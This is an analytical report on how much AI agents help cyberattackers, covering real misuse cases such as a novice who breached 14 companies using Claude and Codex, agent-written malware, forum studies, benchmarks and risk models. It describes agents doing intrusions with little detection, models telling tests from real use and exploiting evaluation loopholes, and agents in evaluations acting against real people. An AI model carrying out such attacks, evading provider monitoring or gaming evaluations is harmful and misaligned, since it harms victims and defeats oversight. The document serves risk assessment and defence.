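The analyst would report that the number of professionals had more than doubled, although nobody had changed tier. The analyst would also underestimate the uplift among novices, because the 400 who gained most would no longer count as novices. To avoid both errors, the analyst would need a measure of each person's skill from before they used AI, as with NeuroGrid's rankings.

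Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that ran automated searches for flaws in security products. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Judged by that output, the group belongs in the top tier, but two of its members were undergraduates, which shows how hard it has become to sort attackers by skill.

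### The 14-company case

The beginner who breached 14 companies left an unusually complete record. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he had copied Claude Code and Codex onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion and gave the files to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including one in which he asked Claude to help edit a CV containing his full name. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude researched the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code and collected the data.

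The logs show what the attacker did and what the agent did, so they are strong evidence that a person with little skill can break into real companies with an agent. RAND's retest is weaker evidence of this because its own researchers ran the agent against practice targets.

The logs are less useful for measuring uplift. We can't calculate a success rate without the number of companies he tried and failed to breach. We also can't confirm from the logs that he made any money, or tell what he could have done with ready-made tools. If some of the 14 companies had well-known weaknesses, a free scanner and a published exploit might have been enough to breach them.

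### The exploit that Google attributed to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, but the attacker needed a valid password first. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had tutorial-style explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

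The style of the code is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the script. Google points out that the flaw was an error of logic, which models spot more easily than conventional scanning tools do. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but people find such flaws too. Style will also become less informative as more programmers use AI for everything they write, and it won't reveal the use of AI if attackers tidy up their code.

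According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the criminals' implementation probably hindered the exploit's use. Google also thinks it may have stopped the attack by discovering the plan. This zero-day developed with AI may therefore have done no damage.

### Malware built by an agent

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents save time on writing malware itself. It describes VoidLink, modular malware that an agent wrote almost entirely, probably under one person's direction. The developer left source code and planning documents exposed on a server. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December the malware worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

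The documents, which a model wrote, present the project as 30 weeks of work for three teams. This suggests a thirtyfold saving in calendar time, but nobody measured a real team doing the work, and the first version of the plan allowed only 20 weeks. VoidLink also kept gaining features after the first week, so that week's work can't be compared with the whole plan.

The estimate of labour saved depends almost entirely on what we assume. If the first version contained a fifth of the planned work, and one programmer could have written it in six weeks, the agent saved five person-weeks out of six. If it contained all of the planned work, and each team would have had two people, one person-week with the agent replaced 180 without it. The agent almost certainly saved a lot of coding time, because 88,000 lines in a week is more than 12,000 a day, far more than anyone could write by hand. Researchers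 could measure the saving by asking experienced programmers to build a harmless program of similar size from an equally detailed specification, with agents assigned at random to half of the programmers.

Check Point Research gave VoidLink's specifications to the same coding tool and quickly got similar code, which supports its account of how the developer worked. But the test didn't include writing the specifications, where the developer's skill may have mattered most. Check Point regards VoidLink as an example of what AI can do for capable malware developers, and it is weak evidence about novices.

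### Whether prior skill still matters

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on AI session logs and other files that attackers left behind. It concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. One person with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but had trouble fixing or changing the tool. More skilled attackers built sophisticated systems that they could keep improving.

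Guru and colleagues found that skill was a weak predictor of risk, which seems to contradict Cisco Talos. However, their score measures how worrying someone's use of the model is, while Cisco Talos judged what attackers managed to build. A novice and an expert who ask for the same dangerous program may get similar scores, even if only the expert can make it reliable. Neither result shows whether novices or experts gain more from AI, because experts already built better malware before AI.

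Finding AI in an attacker's logs doesn't prove that it contributed to an attack. One person in Cisco Talos' collection used AI to run and repair servers and also operated a network of hijacked machines that mined cryptocurrency, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect the AI to the creation of the mining tools. In another case, an agent built a bulk email system but spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused, so an estimate of time saved has to subtract the time spent on those repairs.

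### What criminals write on forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) doubt that AI has helped malware authors much so far. They searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, selected 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. People who could already program said models saved them time, mostly on ordinary tasks, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than models. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model discovering a new vulnerability or making malware meaningfully better.

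Most of that period came before the strongest agents, so they added threads up to July 2026. By then, forum members commonly used Claude for coding, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Many people announced programs they had finished with AI, then found they couldn't make money from them.

Hughes and colleagues think this is because programming was never the main obstacle. Criminals can copy scripts or rent malware cheaply, but find it harder to attract customers, collect payments and avoid bans. If so, agents mostly improve a step that was already easy, and a malware author could become much more productive without earning much more.

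Their conclusion relies partly on the lack of AI-based tools and guides for sale on the forums. If AI were producing large gains, they argue, people would be selling these, as they did with earlier innovations. This is reasonable, because sellers want attention and AI attracts it. But someone with a profitable method may keep it quiet, and the archive doesn't cover invitation-only groups. There may also be little demand for special tools because the ordinary ones are good enough. When forum members asked for certain AI bots, others generally told them to use mainstream products, and the attacker in the 14-company case used the ordinary version of Claude.

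*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, also only partly supports the idea that AI lowers barriers to crime. It divides fraud into six stages and finds AI mainly in the early ones, where people acquire tools and learn techniques. Only eight of more than 1,000 AI-related events involve carrying out the fraud or extracting the money. In the stage with the most discussion of AI, posts about it attract no more engagement than other posts, which suggests that it has become routine there. If people stop mentioning a tool once everybody uses it, counting mentions will understate its use.

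### Who gets caught

A provider can ban only its own users. If Google is right that the criminals with the zero-day didn't use Gemini, Google's account records would contain nothing about them. People who run a model on their own computers don't appear in any provider's records.

Providers also miss many of the attackers who do use their products. In more than 1,000 sessions in the 14-company case, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. A provider relying on these flags would have seen very little of the attacker's activity.

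Careless attackers are easier to catch and probably less skilled on average, so records of banned accounts probably underrepresent skilled attackers. Suppose 900 novices and 100 professionals misuse a model, and the provider catches 30% of the novices but only 3% of the professionals. It would ban 270 novices and three professionals, so professionals would make up about 1% of the banned accounts but 10% of the attackers. Investigators also depend on carelessness. They learned how VoidLink's developer and the 14-company attacker worked only because both left their files accessible to others. VoidLink's developer was careless but capable, so carelessness is only loosely linked to low skill.

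Published cases have the opposite bias, because companies choose the striking ones. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small-scale experiments as a major trend. We therefore can't estimate the usual effect of AI by averaging such cases.

An account also may not correspond to one person. The attacker who targeted the 14 companies used a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer, and Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. A provider could mistake the owner of a stolen account for a criminal, or assess two people's skill as if they were one person. It may also count someone several times if they open a new account after each ban.

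An account can also be banned for an attempt that harmed no one. The state group with the highest possible risk score tried to get into roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Anthropic. Cisco Talos found one attacker's list of 9,180 machines to steal passwords and keys from. The collected files appeared to come from 54 of those machines, or 0.6%.

### The missing comparison

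*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. This case shows that such attacks happen outside the laboratory, but not how common they are. The same study reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up familiar work, including writing and debugging malware, and rarely for novel attacks.

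None of these records shows what the same attackers would have done without AI. In its September report, Anthropic tries to assess how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of attacks. It reports that one intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. We don't know how long a similar intruder would have taken without AI, so we can't tell how many hours it saved. Google reports that a North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits, and judges that the resulting collection would be impractical to manage without AI. That expert judgement may well be right, but it isn't a measurement of what the group could have managed unaided.

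Service outages could provide part of the missing comparison. When a popular agent goes offline for several hours, attackers lose access at a time they didn't choose. Researchers could check whether decoy machines are attacked less during those hours than during the same hours in other weeks. A drop would show that some attackers depended on the agent, though it could understate the effect because others might switch to a different model.

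Outages are too short to reveal much about malware authors, whose projects can last for weeks or months. Forum archives might work better. The Cambridge archive goes back more than 15 years, so researchers could count each seller's product releases and updates from before agents existed. They could then estimate agents' effect on release rates with a difference-in-differences comparison of sellers who adopted agents early and similar sellers who adopted them later, provided that the two groups' release rates had followed similar trends before either group adopted agents.

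## Do benchmark scores predict real uplift?

Developers can benchmark a new model before releasing it, whereas a trial takes months and evidence of misuse often appears only after an attacker has been careless. Companies and governments therefore often have to judge a model by its benchmark scores. But a benchmark has no control group, so it measures what a model can do, not how much it helps an attacker. A model can score very well on tasks that attackers could already do without it or never need to do.

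### Harm scores and capability scores

Harm scores depend on both what a model can do and whether it complies. Evaluators often measure capability with the safeguards switched off, so capability scores and harm scores can diverge. A weak model may comply with every request but write code that fails, and a strong model that refuses most requests may still give excellent help with the rest.

Scores for two OpenAI models show how much different measures can diverge. OpenAI measured how often each model refused requests designed to get past its safeguards. Irregular, a lab that tests models for developers and governments, scored them on single tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI ran them on Zero Energy, the better-secured simulated network in its December test.

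| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of disallowed cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Single tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |

By the first row, GPT-6 Astra is the safer product. By most of the others, it is the better tool for an attacker. A rough way to combine the two is:

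working help = share of requests answered × share of answers that work

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's answers work 10% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's work 60% of the time (both rates are invented). Sol, the older model, answers 41% of requests, so it would give working help with 4.1% of them. Astra refuses far more often and answers only 8.5%, but it would give working help with 5.1%.

A harm score also describes only one model, and attackers can choose among many. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. They were also cheaper. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was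 considerably weaker.

If every closed model refused perfectly, attackers would fall back on open models, which are some months behind. By AISI's February estimate, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a third and a little over half as long as the best closed models can. Refusals therefore have a real but temporary benefit.

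For the same reason, a refusal rate means less for an open model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection that refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm. That looks similar to GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%, although the tests differ. But AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often undo its refusal training, and nobody can monitor or ban them. Beam's figure applies to the model as Reflection released it, and an attacker may use a modified version.

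### Script Kiddie Uplift

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, is one of the few studies to use the same tasks to measure a model's compliance, the quality of its code and its effect on people. A script kiddie is an opportunistic attacker with little skill who typically relies on other people's tools. Che and colleagues chose eight tasks that such a person might realistically try, covering five stages of an attack, and divided each into steps that experts had checked for feasibility.

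Ten models from four families rarely refused the steps, even though the same models recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most of them wrote functionally complete code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote the code closest to ready for use. Requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful result, so a harm score based on single, obviously harmful requests will make a model look safer than it is.

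The effect on people was smaller. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those given a nearly complete program written by a model got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71. The group with code did better on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, one group or the other would lead on at least seven about 7% of the time. In a second analysis, which compared results task by task, a randomly chosen attempt with code had an estimated 59% chance of beating one without, where 50% would mean no effect and the plausible range was 46% to 72%. The code probably helped, but by less than one step on average.

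Weaker participants seem to have gained more. Among people who worked both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers. This resembles the possible skill-levelling in RAND's trial, but part of it may be chance. Suppose a novice finishes two steps below average without AI, half of that through bad luck, and the top performers finish two steps above. On the next attempt, the novice should finish only one step below average, closing a quarter of the four-step gap without any help. Whether this affected the result depends on how Che and colleagues identified the weaker performers. Ranking people by a separate test taken beforehand would avoid the problem.

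### Cyber ranges

A single task is a poor model of an intrusion, so evaluators have built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws that let an attacker move from one machine to the next. An agent starts with some access and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack. UK AISI's first two ranges simulated a corporate network, where the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and an industrial control system, where it takes seven steps.

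UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Increasing the token budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%. Each further tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of a plateau.

If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would average nearly 16 steps at 100 million tokens, where AISI's first tests stopped. If the same trend continued, it would average about 21 steps at a billion tokens, and each run would cost around $850. The weakest attacker on RAND's scale could afford one such run.

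Counting steps can mislead because some take much longer than others. The best early run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps would have taken a human expert only about six of the estimated 14 hours, or 43%. AISI has since estimated that the whole attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours. That is about 40% more time for the same steps, so small differences between models measured in hours don't mean much.

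Models improved on both ranges within months. In February, no tested model averaged more than 1.4 of the seven steps on the industrial range. By May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed that range in three of ten attempts and the corporate range in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

In the latest result, on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That implies a true success rate above about 78% (at the 95% level). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. But the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

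These results also show how little single-task scores reveal about a whole attack. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's network attack tasks, which sounds close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%, yet it never solved Zero Energy. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one:

at 94% per step: 0.94³² ≈ 14%

at 85% per step: 0.85³² ≈ 0.6%

Real agents can go back and retry a step, so their chances should be better than this. But two models that score almost the same on single tasks can still differ enormously on a long chain of tasks.

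### Time horizons

To calculate a time horizon, evaluators find the length of task, in expert hours, at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. One common way is to fit a curve in which H is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ H)^k)

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks and had help from ten professional security experts. The study measured each model's 50% horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks the model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached about three hours with two million tokens per task. A horizon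 means little without its success rate. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length (k = 1), a model with a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours has an 80% horizon of only 47 minutes.

The token budget matters at least as much. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget fivefold, to ten million tokens, increased its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of growth on the trend.

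AISI's estimates use an 80% success level and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Its February doubling time of 4.7 months was fairly robust to the choice of models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The task lengths are less certain, because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer.

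Mythos Preview then completed all six tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time and the sixth after AISI removed the cap. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can no longer show whether these models could complete longer ones. AISI says it couldn't calculate a time horizon without the cap. A reliable estimate of the Astra models' horizon would require longer tasks.

### Testing predictive validity

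Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the outcome people care about. Universities test it for admissions exams by comparing students' exam scores with their later grades. To test it for attacker uplift, researchers would need a benchmark score and a measured uplift for each of many models. They could then calculate the correlation, which is 1 if a higher score always goes with proportionally more uplift and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. To be statistically significant, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 with five models or 0.63 with ten. Human trials haven't produced five comparable estimates, partly because RAND gave its participants several models at once. For now, we can only check whether scores and outcomes have roughly agreed.

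Some scores from 2025 would have been misleading. Che and colleagues rated the code of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most usable, but RAND's participants had access to both models and almost none completed the harder attack chains. Time horizons would have been a better guide. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after every model in that trial. Such models were unlikely to get novices through chains that most people couldn't finish in eight hours. By the time of RAND's retest, 50% horizons had grown to about three hours, and agents solved the same challenges. This is only one before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that tests of long tasks predict uplift better than ratings of code.

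A high score on old flaws may not predict a high score on new ones. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known Chrome flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the lower figure is more relevant to attackers who exploit recently published flaws.

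A high-scoring model can also provide little uplift when other tools have already found most of what it would find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when it examined curl, whose developers had already used several AI scanners. The model was as skilled on curl as on every other program, but there was little left to find. An attacker's gain from a new model likewise depends on how good the previous model was and how much defenders have already fixed.

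Recorded exploitation has risen much more slowly than benchmark scores. Time horizons that double every 4.7 to 5.7 months grow four- to sixfold in a year, whereas CISA added 37% more flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities than it had the year before. Even if AI caused that entire increase, each doubling of the time horizon came with only about 13–16% more newly listed flaws. Exploitation needn't rise in step with scores, because a model that can handle longer tasks doesn't create more criminals, and a count of exploited flaws can miss additional attacks on flaws already listed.

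Any effect on real attacks may also be delayed. In early November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It largely blamed hacking frameworks that attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

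Scores had jumped in April and attacks followed about five months later, which fits the four-to-seven-month lag of open models. The timing could easily be a coincidence, and a rise in attacks that use AI doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall. The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. If that is right, attackers have mainly gained speed, scale and lower costs, which a benchmark that records only whether a model completes a task would not predict.

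### Attacks without a set target

Most benchmarks tell the agent what to attack. The security companies Wiz and Irregular tested how much this matters, using ten scenarios based on well-known incidents. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports that agents solved nine of the ten when they had a specific objective, sometimes for a few dollars. They solved fewer when they had to work across a broad environment without one, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Some agents tried many routes without following any of them far, and others kept varying a method that had already failed.

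If a run cost the same in both settings, the chance of success per run fell by 50–60%. A score from tests with a set target could therefore overstate an unguided agent's success by a factor of two or more. The difference hardly matters for cheap attacks, since a $4 attack would cost $8 to $10, which is still trivial for a criminal. It matters more when the search is expensive or when each failed attempt could alert a defender.

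The study also suggests that a human expert can help by pointing the agent at a promising system and abandoning dead ends, so the agent's unguided score would understate experts' uplift. A novice can name a company to attack but may not notice when the agent is stuck. Newer agents probably need less of this help. The two Astra models found a route into Zero Energy, where none had been deliberately planted, though AISI had given them an objective.

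### The same gap in biology

Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, so a larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether they help beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models. As in RAND's trial, very few people in either group completed the whole workflow, and AI access made no significant difference to how many did.

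The AI group was still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less success with AI) to 2.62. Che and colleagues' novices also made more progress with AI. So a high benchmark score may predict help with the early parts of a job better than it predicts help with finishing it.

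The biology result shouldn't be applied directly to hacking, because the models could advise participants but couldn't do the lab work for them. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they needed to see the techniques performed. An attack consists mostly of commands that a coding agent can run itself, so the gap between scores and uplift should be smaller for hacking with agents than it was for biology with the chatbots of 2025.

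### How scores can understate risk

Benchmarks may also understate how capable models would be in an attacker's hands. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Scores will be too low if a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, but they may be too high if it exploits a loophole.

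Weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's full ability, has a more predictable effect: it makes scores too low. AISI uses a simple harness and a small token budget for its time horizons so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Attackers have no reason to accept such limits. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks with extra training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

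Benchmarks usually leave out human help too, such as the hints that let the best agent in the university contest solve two more challenges. An expert working with an agent can therefore achieve more than either the agent's score or the expert's record suggests.

Safety precautions can also lower scores. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. After agents used it to act against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened access, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. An agent that can't look something up online may fail at a task that a criminal's agent, with internet access, would complete.

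Finally, some tasks may be impossible. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 known flaws into exploits that run code of the attacker's choice. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of the flaws allow this in the standard setting. If that limit applies to GPT-6 Astra's reported score of 42.4%, the model solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

### What a score can be used for

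A low score can help rule out a danger. If a well-equipped agent with a generous budget keeps failing, novices who rely on it will probably fail too. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest cyber threshold. That level covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular later found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is some evidence that it had not reached that level.

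Evaluators often run too few trials to rule out that a model can do a task. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 26%. Even a 5% success rate would be useful to an attacker. At $50 a run, $1,000 buys 20 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Showing that the success rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, which would cost $15,000 at $50 each.

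Scores can also rank models if the tests are hard enough. Epoch AI pooled about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and found the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests they compared and partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. A few runs on a single cyber range can't establish which model is better. Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, but two equally good models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such tests.

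A warning needs less precision than a forecast, because defenders only need to know that a danger is growing and roughly how soon to act. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations, on the day AISI published its Zero Energy result. Using a score to support a warning like this is reasonable even if nobody can say how many extra break-ins the score implies. Patching and better login security are worth having anyway, so a false alarm would waste relatively little.

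To forecast harm, researchers would need to know how many attackers there are and how often each one tries, with and without AI. Murray and colleagues use these numbers as inputs to their models. Researchers would also need success rates against defended networks and the delay between a model's release and its adoption by criminals. Evasion is especially important for malware authors, because malware that antivirus software catches at once is worth little, even if an agent wrote it quickly. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra hardly improved at avoiding detection, though it improved on almost everything else.

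The relationship between scores and human uplift is also unknown, and finding it with one trial per model would take too long. At the two trials a year that METR's reflection proposes, collecting ten pairs of scores and uplift estimates would take five years, in which time horizons would double about 13 times at AISI's February rate. A single trial could instead randomly assign novices to models from several generations, which would yield several pairs from one round of recruitment. Open-weight models make this practical because their developers can't withdraw or change them, so researchers could also include the same old model in every trial for comparison.

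## Combining the evidence in a risk model

Benchmark scores and misuse records each cover part of the problem. A risk model combines such partial evidence into an estimate of the harm AI adds in a year. The usual calculation applies the four factors of Murray and colleagues to each skill tier separately and adds up the results:

expected harm per year = sum over skill tiers of (attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success)

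Analysts calculate the harm once without AI and once with it, and the difference is the harm AI adds. They use different kinds of evidence to estimate the four factors.

| Factor | Evidence that informs it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Banned accounts, forum posts, investigators' logs | Many attackers escape notice |
| Attempts per attacker | Hours and dollars per attempt in trials, competitions and test runs | Attackers may not spend the time they save on more attacks |
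| Chance of success | Trials, cyber ranges, logs of real break-ins | Most test targets have no defenders, and few records cover failed attacks |
| Damage per success | Ransom payments, surveys of victims' recovery costs | Victims hide losses, and a few huge ones can dominate the average |

Exploit prices and time-to-exploit reflect several factors at once, so they are more useful for checking a finished estimate than for estimating any one of them.

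### Novices and experts in an invented example

Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $10,000. AI raises their success rate from 1% to 5%. Experts make 20 attempts, succeed 30% of the time and cause $5 million of damage per success. AI doubles their attempts to 40.

| Tier | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Uplift | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 × 1% × $10,000 = $0.1 million | 1,000 × 5% × $10,000 = $0.5 million | 5 | $0.4 million |
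| Experts | 20 × 30% × $5 million = $30 million | 40 × 30% × $5 million = $60 million | 2 | $30 million |

The experts' twofold uplift adds 75 times as much harm as the novices' fivefold uplift, because the experts were already doing far more damage.

The ranking depends on how many novices there are. With AI, each novice attempt causes $400 more harm on average (4% × $10,000), so novices add as much harm as the experts once they make 75,000 attempts. If each novice makes ten attempts a year, reaching that total takes 7,500 novices instead of 100. Fewer are needed if AI draws novices in, because all the harm these newcomers do then counts as added.

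| Novices with AI | Added harm if all were already active | Added harm if only 100 were active before |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 1,000 | $4 million | $4.9 million |
| 7,500 | $30 million | $37.4 million |
| 20,000 | $80 million | $99.9 million |

In the second case, the ranking reverses at about 6,000 novices. It would also reverse with the original 100 novices if AI let them attack companies that lose about $600,000 per break-in. So even a trial that measured novices' uplift perfectly might not show which tier matters more.

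### Google DeepMind's cost scores

There is no standard way to build such a model. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, estimate attackers' costs instead of harm. They choose a set of common attack types, identify the stages that take up most of an attacker's resources, and test whether an AI model can do that work. The tests are meant to produce a cost differential score, which rises with the model's potential to make attacks cheaper.

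To find which stages of an attack cost the most, researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 well-known attacks without AI. The researchers converted days of work into dollars at a rate of $500,000 per year of work. On average, weaponization, which includes writing malware, accounted for 36% of the cost, reconnaissance for 19%, exploitation for 10% and installation for 3%.

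These shares limit what an attacker can save by automating a single stage:

total saving = stage's share of the cost × fraction of that stage's cost saved

A coding agent that wrote malware at no cost would reduce the cost of an average attack by at most 36%. Halving the cost of weaponization would reduce it by 18%, and eliminating the cost of installation would reduce it by only 3%.

The shares of labour and equipment in the total cost also depend on wages. Suppose a stage takes $90,000 of labour at Google's rate and $10,000 of equipment. For an attacker who earns $30,000 a year, which Murray and colleagues assume for a Russian security professional, the same labour costs $5,400. Equipment then makes up 65% of the total cost instead of 10%, so an agent that saves labour reduces this attacker's total cost by a smaller percentage.

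Inferring costs from test results is harder to justify. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 30% in malware development and about 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. But a 30% success rate doesn't imply a 30% saving, because one success may replace weeks of work and each failure takes time to check.

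A cost score also doesn't measure how many more attacks people would launch if attacks became cheaper. Google's bounty records provided an estimate of how bug hunters respond to higher pay, but there seems to be no comparable figure for attackers.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues estimate harm directly, for nine scenarios that range from an amateur's phishing to espionage by a top state team. They first estimate each factor without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. Experts then judge how the factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, and BountyBench, which uses flaws that earned bounties. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that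 range.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates. It draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the combined estimate is. Each repetition uses only one expert's estimates, so a pessimist's high values are multiplied together.

One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, the estimate is

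10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The simulation gave these results with AI:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely yearly harm | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models of October 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| A model that has saturated both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The numbers in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues prompted to answer as five different security experts. They used a model because the nine scenarios required thousands of estimates and only nine of the 43 people they approached agreed to take part. Those nine people also assessed this scenario, and they expected AI to increase harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. Leading models have improved a great deal since October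 2025, so the second row is probably the better guide to late 2026.

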